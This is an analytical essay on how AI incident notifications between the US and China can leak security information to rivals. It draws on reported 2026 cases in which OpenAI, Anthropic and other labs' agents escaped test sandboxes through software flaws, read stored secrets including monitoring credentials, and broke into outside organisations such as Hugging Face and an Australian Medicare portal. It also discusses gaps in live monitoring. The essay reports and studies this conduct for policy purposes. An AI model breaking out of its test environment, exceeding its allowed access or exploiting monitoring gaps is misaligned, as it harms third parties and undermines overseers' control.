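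Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized the account for omitting indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as server addresses) that defenders use to check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Some also doubted Anthropic's estimate that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the work. Publishing the traces would have answered part of the criticism, but it would also have shown the operators which servers to abandon. In an early version of the account, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The operators would have known immediately that the first figure was wrong.

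Anthropic was more specific in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges and train their own models on them. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Any of the companies that kept records could then calculate how much of its activity Anthropic had detected. If MiniMax had logged 14 million exchanges, Anthropic had caught about 93% of them, but if it had logged 40 million, Anthropic had caught only about a third. A single total for all three companies would have made this calculation much harder.

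Anthropic said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This detail made the accusation more vivid, but it also showed MiniMax that Anthropic had been watching its accounts during the copying, closely enough to notice a change within a day. An operator who learns this may suspect that any account still working is being watched.

Critics of the February statement mostly attacked Anthropic's standing to complain. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, pointed out that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work without permission. Another problem is that DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, a small amount of data for training a large model. It is also hard to tell from a count of exchanges whether a company was copying a model or mainly comparing it with its own. If Anthropic mistook ordinary testing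 for copying, DeepSeek learned that its rival's monitoring raises false alarms.

Karson and Koh's proposed channel would exclude hostile acts by a state, but a government may have to send a warning before it knows whether an act was hostile. Hugging Face was in that position on 17 July, when OpenAI, a customer, contacted it about the breach. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face could also easily have shared evidence with OpenAI by sending its logs to one of OpenAI's commercial models for analysis.

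In that case, OpenAI would have welcomed more feedback, because it had not intended the attack. Hugging Face's reply about the cancelled credentials let it recognise its own models as the cause. A state whose laboratory has lost control of an agent needs facts such as the times, the affected machines and the servers the agent used, but a state that sent the agent deliberately would use those facts to hide the next one. Whoever sends the report usually can't tell which kind of state is receiving it, and a reply of "this was not ours" would not settle the question.

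### Whether a prompt report deters

A fast, accurate notification can also make the reporter safer, because it shows a rival that someone is watching. In the earlier example of the weekend theft, success was worth 1 unit to the rival and being caught meant a loss of 3. A rival that put the chance of an unwatched weekend at 80% could therefore expect to gain 0.2 units from an attempt. Suppose a notification then shows that staff caught and stopped an incident on a Sunday within an hour, and that such a report is four times as likely from a developer that watches its systems at weekends as from one that doesn't. The rival's estimate of the chance that the weekend is unwatched falls to 50%, and it now expects to lose 1 unit from an attempt.

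A would-be thief would find both discouragement and encouragement in OpenAI's record. The alert on 19 July came at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, and responders were stopping the tests by 10:30, so someone was evidently working that weekend. But less than three hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including, as Axios reported, credentials for the monitoring tool itself. If a model's files took up two terabytes, a thief copying one gigabit per second would need about four and a half hours, less time than OpenAI took to begin stopping the tests. Deterrence therefore depends less on the alert than on whether anyone acts on it before the thief has finished.

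A rival should also be wary of a run of fast detections, because nobody can report an incident they haven't noticed. Suppose a developer notices half its incidents within two days and the other half after 100 days. At the end of the first month, it has noticed only the quickly detected half, so every notification about that month's incidents shows a delay of two days or less. Its monitoring looks excellent even though it has so far missed half the incidents. A government can create the same impression on purpose by choosing which incidents to report, so a suspicious rival would give less weight to its fast detections.

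Evidence that such reports deter anyone is hard to get. If the people behind the espionage and copying campaigns had either given up after Anthropic's statements or used them to hide better, their activity would have disappeared from the company's records.

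## What a report shows about security weaknesses

Even when a notification shows that the reporter detected an incident quickly, the reporter also has to explain what went wrong, and usually some part of its defences had failed. The explanation can reveal four kinds of weakness, some of which stay useful to a rival much longer than others.

| Weakness | General example | When it stops being useful to a rival |
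|---|---|---|
| A flaw that is still open | A server program that nobody has fixed yet | When the reporter repairs it, often within days |
| A flaw repaired here but present elsewhere | The same program, still unfixed, at a power company | When the slowest user has upgraded |
| A habit of the organisation | Many systems sharing one login, or staff closing alerts too early | When people change how they work |
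| Dependence on a supplier | A laboratory that gets all its software through one company's product | When the laboratory stops using the product |

The Hugging Face intrusion involved all four. OpenAI's agents had exploited Artifactory, JFrog software that OpenAI ran on its own machines to supply them with software packages. Artifactory still had an unpatched flaw when OpenAI publicly described the intrusion on 21 July. A week later a fix existed, but other users still had to install it. OpenAI had also given many of its research jobs the same login, and its staff had let a test continue after an alert in June. Because the test environment depended on Artifactory, any new flaw in that product was a possible way out of it.

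A flaw that the reporter has already repaired may do most harm to other people. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, explains that the company's cloud customers were already protected, while customers who ran the software themselves had to upgrade. On the same day JFrog (2026) published the official record of one flaw, which credited an OpenAI researcher with finding it but didn't link it to the incident. American officials knew of no attacks using the flaw at that point, but by 11 September the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, had added it to its list of flaws under active attack, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes. Wiz's *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere* describes attackers combining it with two others in the same product. By then, a description of the flaw posed little danger to OpenAI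 but a lot to a hospital that hadn't upgraded.

### Why habits and suppliers outlast a repair

A patch fixes only flaws that somebody has found, and the same product may contain others. After rebuilding the server and blocking the agents' route, OpenAI told JFrog about a first flaw on 6 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and six minutes into 8 July (UTC) the agents were back on the internet, using a separate flaw in the same product. JFrog says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. If JFrog was counting from the outage in early July, that system withstood at most about a day of testing.

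JFrog disclosed another serious flaw on 28 August. According to Forkast, the company's chief technology officer said the flaw was unrelated to the OpenAI case. Spies who had learned in July that a target relied on Artifactory could have read JFrog's announcement and tried to break in before the target upgraded. They could also have obtained a copy of the product and searched it for flaws in private, for as long as they liked.

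OpenAI avoided at least part of this risk by removing Artifactory from the affected research environment after 20 July. It had already stopped the tests that used Artifactory. Most organisations would find it much harder to drop a supplier in the middle of their work, and would then depend on the replacement.

A supplier may also publish facts about its customer. In an update to its post after OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, JFrog said the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). If all of that fell between 8 and 13 July, about 22,000 chips were running around the clock. If it began on 20 April, when agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory, the average was about 1,500. These estimates are loose because JFrog did not give the period. A government that leaves such figures out of a notification still can't remove them from a supplier's blog.

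Habits persist after a rule changes because the reasons for them remain. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs within a day or so of the July outage, but that did not remove the pressure to save time, which leads people to share logins and to close alerts early, since most alerts turn out to be harmless. It is also hard to check whether a habit has gone. An administrator can search a network for an outdated program in minutes, but cannot search for whether the person on duty overnight will stop an expensive test.

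On 21 July, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while the flaws were being fixed. A rival could infer that speed had been one reason for the looser controls, and that researchers would want those looser controls back after the fixes. The second inference looks weaker now, since OpenAI presented most of its new controls in August as permanent requirements.

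### Between notice and repair

Until every user has repaired a reported flaw, the same information about it helps both defenders and attackers. If a notification names a product and the part that failed, an administrator can switch that part off, but a hacker also learns where to look.

OpenAI dealt with this by withholding the product's name at first. Its statement of 21 July mentioned only a "package registry cache proxy", because the maker was still working on a fix. JFrog announced the fix on 27 July, and OpenAI named Artifactory the next day, as Fortune (2026) reported. The delay probably reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because few widely used products fit the description. In those six days, a capable reader could have drawn up a short list and searched each product, knowing that at least one had an unfixed flaw.

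Defenders in other countries quickly used the published information. On 31 July the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL) published an advisory on the repaired flaws, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), which refers readers to OpenAI's statement.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published fix, by comparing the old code with the new. The Stack reports that outsiders worked out the flaw of 28 August partly this way. The security company watchTowr saw the first attacks three to four days after the disclosure, according to Forkast. Some of the danger therefore exists whether or not anyone sends a notification.

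Suppose a customer installs a fix seven days after its release, and attackers who study the fix need four days to build an attack. The customer is exposed for three days even if nobody sends an early warning. Suppose also that a rival could build an attack in one day from demonstration code that exploits the flaw, or in ten days from a written description of it.

| What the rival receives | Days the customer is exposed | Days added by the notice |
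|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the public fix | 3 | 0 |
| Written description, with the fix | 3 | 0 |
| Demonstration code, with the fix | 6 | 3 |
| Written description, 14 days before the fix | 11 | 8 |
| Demonstration code, 14 days before the fix | 20 | 17 |

In this example, a description sent two weeks before the fix does more damage than demonstration code sent with it. The times are invented, though, and AI models that find and exploit flaws quickly could shrink the difference between a description and demonstration code.

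### When both states use the same software

If only American laboratories used a flawed product, a notification could leave out its name, because Chinese officials wouldn't need it to defend their own systems. If Chinese laboratories also use the product, their systems have the same flaw, and an escaped agent or a criminal gang could exploit it. Withholding the name would then leave them exposed to the danger that the notification is supposed to reduce.

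But the rival may still be tempted to exploit a flaw that its own systems share. It could quietly protect its ministries and best laboratories, then attack foreign users who have not heard about the flaw. It could not easily protect everyone at home this way, because a warning to thousands of companies would soon reach the public. To exploit the flaw, a government would therefore have to leave many of its own companies exposed. Some governments would accept that, particularly for a few weeks.

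The product's maker can often resolve the problem by fixing the flaw for users in both countries at once. OpenAI's staff found the first compromise on 5 July and told JFrog the next day. If Washington had also wanted to warn Beijing, describing the flaw on 6 July would have given Chinese officials a way to exploit other people's systems. On 28 July, Washington could have pointed them to a public fix. In the meantime, it could have warned of an escaped agent and described the signs of its activity without naming the flaw. This would work less well if the agent was already using the flaw against Chinese networks, because Chinese defenders would need to know immediately which flaw it was.

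### Where shared flaws go in China

The best-documented parallel to an AI incident notification is the information about software flaws that companies and governments have exchanged for years. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examines the rules China introduced in 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The rules also forbid researchers to publish demonstration code and, in most cases, to publicise a flaw before a fix exists. The American system relies on voluntary reports to the companies concerned.

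Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go next. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that coordinates responses to computer security emergencies. CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access through its own database. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company known to work for the Chinese military.

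The intelligence ministry also runs its own database. By Cary and Del Rosso's count, 151 security companies supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks.

The study is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence can read the reports, but the evidence of what it does with them is less direct. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and called the new rules a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft based this on less than a year of data. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found evidence that the intelligence ministry held back critical flaws from publication in its database so that hackers could use them.

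The rules can also make sharing one-sided. According to Duo's account of the study, at least one foreign company filed reports with the ministry but received none about flaws that others had found in its products. The number of flaws reported to the company from China also fell sharply.

The rules matter for an AI channel whether the incident is American or Chinese. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which Karson and Koh suggest as the technical recipient of American notifications, is one of the three bodies that issued them. An American official should assume that it could pass a notification to the intelligence services, though its role in issuing the rules does not prove that it would. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory through a flaw in American software, the laboratory would have two days to tell its own government. On the timetable of the OpenAI case, the Chinese ministry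 would have known about the first flaw by 7 July, almost three weeks before JFrog announced its fixes. Chinese officials would have similar worries about warning Washington, since American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations.

### Microsoft and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft shares details of flaws with security companies around the world through its Active Protections Program, so they can protect customers sooner. At least a dozen Chinese companies belong to the program, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Members normally received details at least 24 hours before the public did.

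In 2025 Microsoft told members of its early warning system about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Satter's Reuters article, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, reports that Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. ProPublica adds that the patch Microsoft released on 8 July did not stop the attackers. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The Chinese government denied involvement.

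Nobody has publicly proved that a member of the programme leaked the details. The suspicion rests mainly on the dates. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro called a leak by a member "the likeliest scenario" and noted that most of the attack traffic came from China, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. But the traffic would also have come from China if hackers there had found the flaws themselves. According to The Wire China, the race to repair SharePoint began in mid-May, more than a month before the first notice to members, so the details could have leaked another way. Microsoft investigated and said only that it had "multiple working theories".

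The programme's history makes a leak more believable. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and exposing a major flaw in Windows. In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

Microsoft changed the programme without publicly settling the question. Since July 2025, members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government have received "a more general written description" instead of demonstration code, and only when the patch comes out. In the example above, these members used to get the most damaging kind of notice and now get the kind that adds nothing.

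The change may delay protection for Chinese customers of the affected companies because, as Satter explains, demonstration code helps security staff who have to protect systems in a hurry. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote the Atlantic Council study, nevertheless called it a "fantastic change", because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. The Wire China quotes him on how hard it is for Microsoft to balance protecting its users in China against the chance that somebody will use the information in an attack.

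Microsoft had a protection that a government would lack. Its members sign contracts that forbid them to take part in attacks, and it can expel any member that breaks its contract. If Washington suspected that Beijing had misused a notification, it could complain, send less next time or stop using the channel. Microsoft also restricted members whose governments would see the information, but a notification between states always goes to a government.

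### What a list of corrective measures reveals

A company's planned improvements point to gaps in its other defences as well as its monitoring. A rival could infer a gap from each of the four main headings in OpenAI's 26 August plan of action, then compare it with what OpenAI admitted elsewhere in its report and summary.

| Heading, in short | Likely inference | What OpenAI admitted |
|---|---|---|
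| Harden the security of research infrastructure | Research systems were easier to break out of than managers thought | Limits on internet access "proved insufficient" |
| Monitor models' written reasoning more widely | Some models ran without this monitoring | The monitors did not cover the tests in the incident |
| Accelerate and enforce alignment | Training for safe behaviour had fallen behind | Models took actions outside their tasks, but many of the new methods were in development well before the incident |
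| Centralise and strengthen incident response | Nobody was clearly in charge across teams | Staff handled and escalated early warnings poorly |

The inferences are fairly accurate, so a rival could have learned much of this from the headings alone. The alignment heading is the least reliable, because a reader might wrongly infer from it that OpenAI started this work only after the incident.

The choice of verb affects how much a reader can infer. Suppose companies that lack a control promise to "establish" it 90% of the time, while companies that already have it use that word 5% of the time. A rival who thought it 50% likely that the control was missing would raise that estimate to 95% after reading "establish". "Strengthen" is vaguer. If companies use that word 90% of the time when they lack the control and 45% of the time when they have it, the estimate rises only to 67%. Some companies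 also promise standard good practice to reassure customers, whether or not its absence had anything to do with the incident.

The subheadings on incident response are more revealing than the main heading. OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for misalignment incidents, including who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. A rival would conclude that these rights had been unclear, and that staff might have hesitated in other emergencies too. Such hesitation is a habit, so knowing about it could stay useful to the rival long after OpenAI has fixed every flaw the report describes.

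A report's tenses also show which gaps have closed and which are still open. OpenAI wrote that it had built additional controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet, but was still developing tools to identify and stop tests across the whole company. A reader on 26 August could therefore infer that OpenAI could not yet reliably stop every test at short notice. OpenAI also said that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls while other work needed further upgrades. A government that sent a rival a similar list of finished and unfinished repairs would tell the rival which repairs to expect and roughly how long it had left to exploit the remaining gaps.

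A list of corrective measures can also reveal that a developer has delayed its work. In the same summary, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, remained on hold. This reassured readers that the company was taking the incident seriously, but it also revealed to competitors that a leading American developer had slowed down. A rival government might value that information more than anything it learned about OpenAI's security.

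## What silence, timing and several reports together show

A rival can also draw conclusions when no notification comes. Suppose two governments have agreed to report every incident in which an AI model breaks into an outside organisation, and one of them sends nothing for a year. There may have been no such incident, or there may have been one that nobody noticed, which would point to weak monitoring. The government may also have known about an incident and kept quiet, which would suggest the incident involved something it especially wanted to protect.

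Suppose the rival had put the chance of an incident during the year at 60%. It also thought the other side would notice 70% of incidents and report 80% of those it noticed. The table shows what the rival should believe after a year with no reports, and how its own evidence would change that.

| Explanation | Silence alone | The rival knows an incident happened | The rival also saw the activity stop suddenly |
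|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody noticed | 27% | 68% | 11% |
| The government withheld it | 13% | 32% | 89% |

In the third column, the rival has found traces of the incident, perhaps on one of its own networks. The last column assumes that a sudden stop is 90% likely if the developer's staff know about the activity and 5% likely if they don't.

Outsiders reasoned similarly about the disused German wiki where OpenAI's agents had left thousands of posts. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to known OpenAI addresses visited the site. The researchers who found the posts inferred that OpenAI staff had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour the day after the researchers published their findings in September.

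These inferences depend on a known reporting threshold. The US-China channel has no public one, so a rival would have to consider a fourth explanation for silence, that officials thought the incident too minor to mention. If the channel is also voluntary, as Karson and Koh proposed, a state can stay silent without breaking a commitment. Silence would therefore reveal little in the channel's first year, but more after several years of regular notifications.

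### The radiation stations after Nyonoksa

A gap is most noticeable in data that normally arrives automatically. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, caused a spike in radioactivity in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Seven Russian stations detect radioactive particles and normally send their readings to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. According to Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, some began to go silent two days after the accident, and by 13 August only two were still sending data. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) also reports five silent stations, though other reports say four.

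Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raises the question of how likely such a coincidence is. If each station were out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of five or more of the seven being down together would be about six in a million. But the Russian authorities blamed network problems, and a fault in a shared network could silence several stations at once. The calculation shows that separate breakdowns are very unlikely, but it can't distinguish a network fault from an order to stop.

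The official explanations are more revealing. Meduza (2019) reports that Russian officials first cited a signal failure, and that the foreign ministry then argued Russia was not obliged to share the data. If the equipment had simply failed, the government would have had little need for the second argument. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, explicitly linked the outages to the explosion.

Foreign experts can use such readings, together with wind maps, to locate a source of radiation and work out what it was. The Moscow Times repeated an anonymous industry source's suggestion that the stations may have stopped transmitting to hide which isotopes the accident involved, though one unnamed source is weak evidence. If the suggestion is right, hiding the isotopes also revealed that Russia considered them sensitive.

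The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that by 20 August two stations had resumed and were filling in the missing data. That counts somewhat against a cover-up, but the stations, at Peleduy and Bilibino, are thousands of kilometres east of Nyonoksa, so their readings may have mattered less.

An AI incident channel has no automatic feed, so a missing notification would be much harder to notice. The closest equivalent to a feed would be the small routine exchanges that Karson and Koh want between emergencies. If one side normally answered a monthly test message within the hour and then missed two in a row, the other would probably look for a reason.

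### Delays in China's vulnerability database

A late report is informative only to a reader who knows how long reports usually take. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, from November 2017, compares the Chinese intelligence ministry's flaw database with the American national database over two years, using 17,940 flaws that both had published. The Chinese database was usually quicker, publishing flaws an average of 13 days after public disclosure, compared with 33 for the American one.

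The analysts then looked for exceptions and found 268 flaws that the Americans had published within six days but the Chinese had taken more than 28 days to publish. About 43% of these were high-severity, compared with roughly a third of all flaws. The analysts also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese hacking groups. The Chinese database had been first to publish 43% of flaws overall. At that rate, it would have been first for about 13 of the 32, but it was first for only one.

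These totals are weaker evidence of delay in China than they look. The American database publishes severe flaws fastest, so a search for flaws it published quickly will find a larger share of severe ones even if nobody in China delays anything. The American database also published 31 of the 32 malware flaws within a day of disclosure, which left the Chinese database almost no chance to be first. The Chinese database published 30 of them within six days, well under its average time. Recorded Future ran the same comparison on 13 flaws used by a group associated with the US National Security Agency, and the American database published 11 of them first.

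The individual cases are more convincing. The Chinese database took 57 days to publish a serious flaw in Microsoft Office, and during that time a suspected Chinese group was using it against financial analysts. Another flaw, in phone software that sent users' text messages to a server in China, appeared in the Chinese database 236 days after the American one. When Cisco disclosed several flaws on the same day in April 2017, the Chinese database published the mild ones after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148. The late entries contained no extra analysis, and the ones for Office and the phone software had less detail than the American versions, which makes it less likely that the serious flaws were late because they took longer to check.

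When Recorded Future looked again in February 2018, someone had moved the publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries earlier, by 57 days on average, which erased the delays. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* adds that 72 of another 75 late entries, which the company had not yet identified when it published its first study, had changed in the same way. A sample of ordinary entries showed no changes. Whoever altered the records must have searched for long delays much as the analysts had. The Register's *China ALTERED its public vuln database to conceal spy agency tinkering* (2018) covered the finding that March.

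Recorded Future called the changes a tacit confirmation that the ministry had been assessing flaws for its own use, and saw no other logical explanation. That goes a little too far, because officials embarrassed by slow service would also have had a reason to change the dates. But the changes are good evidence that someone wanted to hide the delays. Anyone with an old copy of the database could also find the important entries by checking which dates had changed.

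A rival that keeps every notification can use the same method. If a government usually reports criminal misuse of a model within two days but takes a month to report accidents in its own laboratories, a vague message about an event that happened a month earlier is probably about an accident.

### When harmless facts combine

A reader with several reports can also learn something significant by combining facts that reveal little or nothing separately. Intelligence agencies call this idea the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traces its history in American law.

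Suppose a rival thinks a laboratory runs 3,000, 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000 agents, and considers the four figures equally likely. It also thinks an incident was equally likely to affect 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20% of them. According to a first notification, the incident affected 600 agents. All four totals remain possible, since 600 is 20% of 3,000, 10% of 6,000, 5% of 12,000 and 2.5% of 24,000. The rival then learns from a follow-up message that the incident affected 5% of the laboratory's agents. The percentage alone would reveal nothing about the total, but combined with the first message it shows that the laboratory runs 12,000 agents.

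Pozen argues that officials can use the mosaic theory to justify withholding anything, because any fact might combine with another that an adversary might have, and nobody outside the government can show otherwise. WNYC Studios, which interviewed him, reported that he considers the theory especially prone to abuse by its nature. According to Just Security, American officials have invoked it more often to refuse requests for documents since the September 2001 attacks. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts it as an uncontroversial description of how information works, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument.

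The argument can be tested. In the terms used earlier for leakage, let $X$ be the answer to the rival's question, $A$ the information it already has and $B$ the new item. Combining adds something beyond the separate items if $B$ reveals more to a reader who has $A$ than to one who doesn't:

$$I(X;B \mid A) > I(X;B)$$

In the example, the percentage gives a rival two bits of information, but only if the rival also has the first message. An official who objects to a field on mosaic grounds should therefore be able to name the question the field would help answer and the other items needed to answer it. Reviewers can then show one group of test readers the draft alone and another group the draft with the earlier messages. If both groups give the same answers, the objection fails. An FBI exercise called "Operation Mosaic", which examined seemingly innocuous information that the government had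 released, is a loose precedent. The bureau's director described it in 1982, and Senior Circuit Judge Williams recalled it in a later court opinion.

A test of this kind can't rule out that the rival could combine a field with something it has obtained secretly. But the same is true of every field in every message, so it isn't a reason to cut any particular one.

### The incidents of 2026 taken together

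Several organisations besides OpenAI and Hugging Face reported AI incidents in the second half of 2026, and their accounts are a fair test of the theory. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were not supposed to have internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests, left a connection open.

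That first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

On 28 July, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They caused no known harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which it no longer does by default in its hacking tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

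In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation during a test, and it blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Google later confirmed that its Gemini models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the OpenAI agent in the Medicare case, by contrast, was researching public spending on medicine, not taking a hacking test. It broke into the statistics service after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

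| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 onwards | Search of old records, 24 July | Up to nearly four months |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | Further search, August | About seven months |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | General security monitoring, 28 July | About three days |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | Search of old records, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |

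A wave of incident reports was published in the summer of 2026, but the incidents go back at least to January. Most came to light because developers had started looking, so the publication dates are better evidence of when developers searched than of when their models became dangerous.

Taken together, the reports show most clearly that the developers shared a supplier. Anthropic named Irregular as its partner in the first three incidents, and later said the same partner had built the test in the fourth. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) names Irregular as the company evaluating Meta's model. Neither developer's account alone would show that two large American developers had incidents in tests run by the same small firm. Irregular had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, though those tests did not necessarily have the same fault. A spy hoping to reach several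 developers' models would take an interest in a supplier that works for three of them.

This inference passes the test for a mosaic because it requires both the Anthropic and the Meta accounts. Other inferences fail because one source is enough. AISI's report states that running models without the safeguards in customers' versions has been common practice in frontier AI tests, so a rival doesn't need to compare the Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI cases to find that pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a figure of nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43, but readers could already work this out by subtraction, since AISI had written that one of the ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that 43 of the 122 runs used Mythos 5.

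Nobody discovered any of the incidents in the table by watching the agent as it worked. AISI admitted that it had no monitoring built for that purpose, and Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Each report covers only one organisation, but together they suggest that leading American and British testers were often not watching their most powerful models live in mid-2026. These incidents probably make the problem look worse than it was, because if live monitoring had stopped an agent before it reached anyone else's systems, there would have been no incident to publish. The information is also becoming outdated, since Anthropic and AISI have both described improvements to their monitoring.

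An organisation's own reports of an incident can conflict. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned selectively and acted recklessly, and it regretted relying so heavily on what they wrote. A rival with only the July account would have underestimated the problem with the models.

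A state that reports an incident doesn't control all the information about it, because other governments publish some of it. Britain described the behaviour of an American company's model in its own report. On 23 November, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare incident. According to Information Age, OpenAI had found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's technical report in August had mentioned only "millions" of rollouts in its study of misbehaviour. If the US government had left the larger figure out of a notification to China, Chinese analysts could still have found it in what was published in Australia.

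The Australian documents also show how easily a reader can misjudge a delay. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 29 days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the choice of a general government mailbox. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If that office had measured OpenAI's delay by when it heard the news, it would have blamed the company for nine days of delay within the government.

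### What a lack of Chinese reports would show

The number of AI incident reports from a country is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that somebody notices and the share of those that somebody publishes. A country that has 20 incidents a year, notices half of them and publishes half of those will produce five reports a year. If any one of the three figures were ten times smaller, it would produce one report every two years, and an outsider could not tell from the count which figure was responsible. There are long American and British accounts of AI incidents, but if a reader found few from Chinese developers or authorities, that alone would not show that Chinese models behave better or that China is hiding something.

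China's rules for software flaws can leave a flaw well known to officials but missing from the public record, which is a reason to expect a low publication rate. But the rules cover flaws in software, and a model that misbehaves without exploiting one might fall under different rules or none. The backdated database entries are a reason to be cautious about official dates, at least in records that the intelligence ministry controls, but they are weak evidence about what a Chinese AI company would publish.

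Chinese developers may also have had fewer incidents of this kind. Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest hacking tasks that AISI and CAISI set it, and a less capable model is less likely to break into a well-defended company. Such a model could still get into a badly defended one. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Developers who haven't searched their records may not know what is in them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published a report, and its first search still missed an incident. Victims may also miss intrusions, as the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July did. A lack of foreign complaints about Chinese agents would therefore be only weak evidence that no intrusions had occurred.

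Even a long, detailed incident report doesn't show that a company has nothing else to disclose. OpenAI's staff had recorded the Medicare breach two weeks before the company published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, but the public learned of the Medicare breach only on 24 September, from the Australian government. METR's report can't fill such gaps because, as Fortune notes, its review covered only about the week spanning the Hugging Face breach.

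If Chinese accounts are scarce, Washington would also start out knowing less about Chinese laboratories than Beijing knows about American ones. Beijing could already read a great deal about how American laboratories test and monitor their models, so another American notification might change its beliefs only slightly. Washington would learn much more from an equally detailed Chinese notification. Filling in the same form just as honestly could therefore put China at a greater disadvantage, even if its models were less capable.

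## Cutting leakage while keeping a report useful

A notification that mentioned only "an AI incident" would leak very little, but the recipient could do nothing with it. How much a drafter can cut depends on what the recipient has to do in response.

### What the recipient has to do

Officials who receive a notification have to recognise the event on their own networks, protect their systems, tell an accident from an attack, and know whether the danger continues. The drafter can cut any field that helps with none of these tasks, and should make the remaining fields as vague as they can be while still helping.

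Some fields are easy to judge this way. If an administrator has the address of a server that escaped agents are using, she can block it and search for past connections to it, and the address reveals little about the developer. The number of chips the developer was running does not help her.

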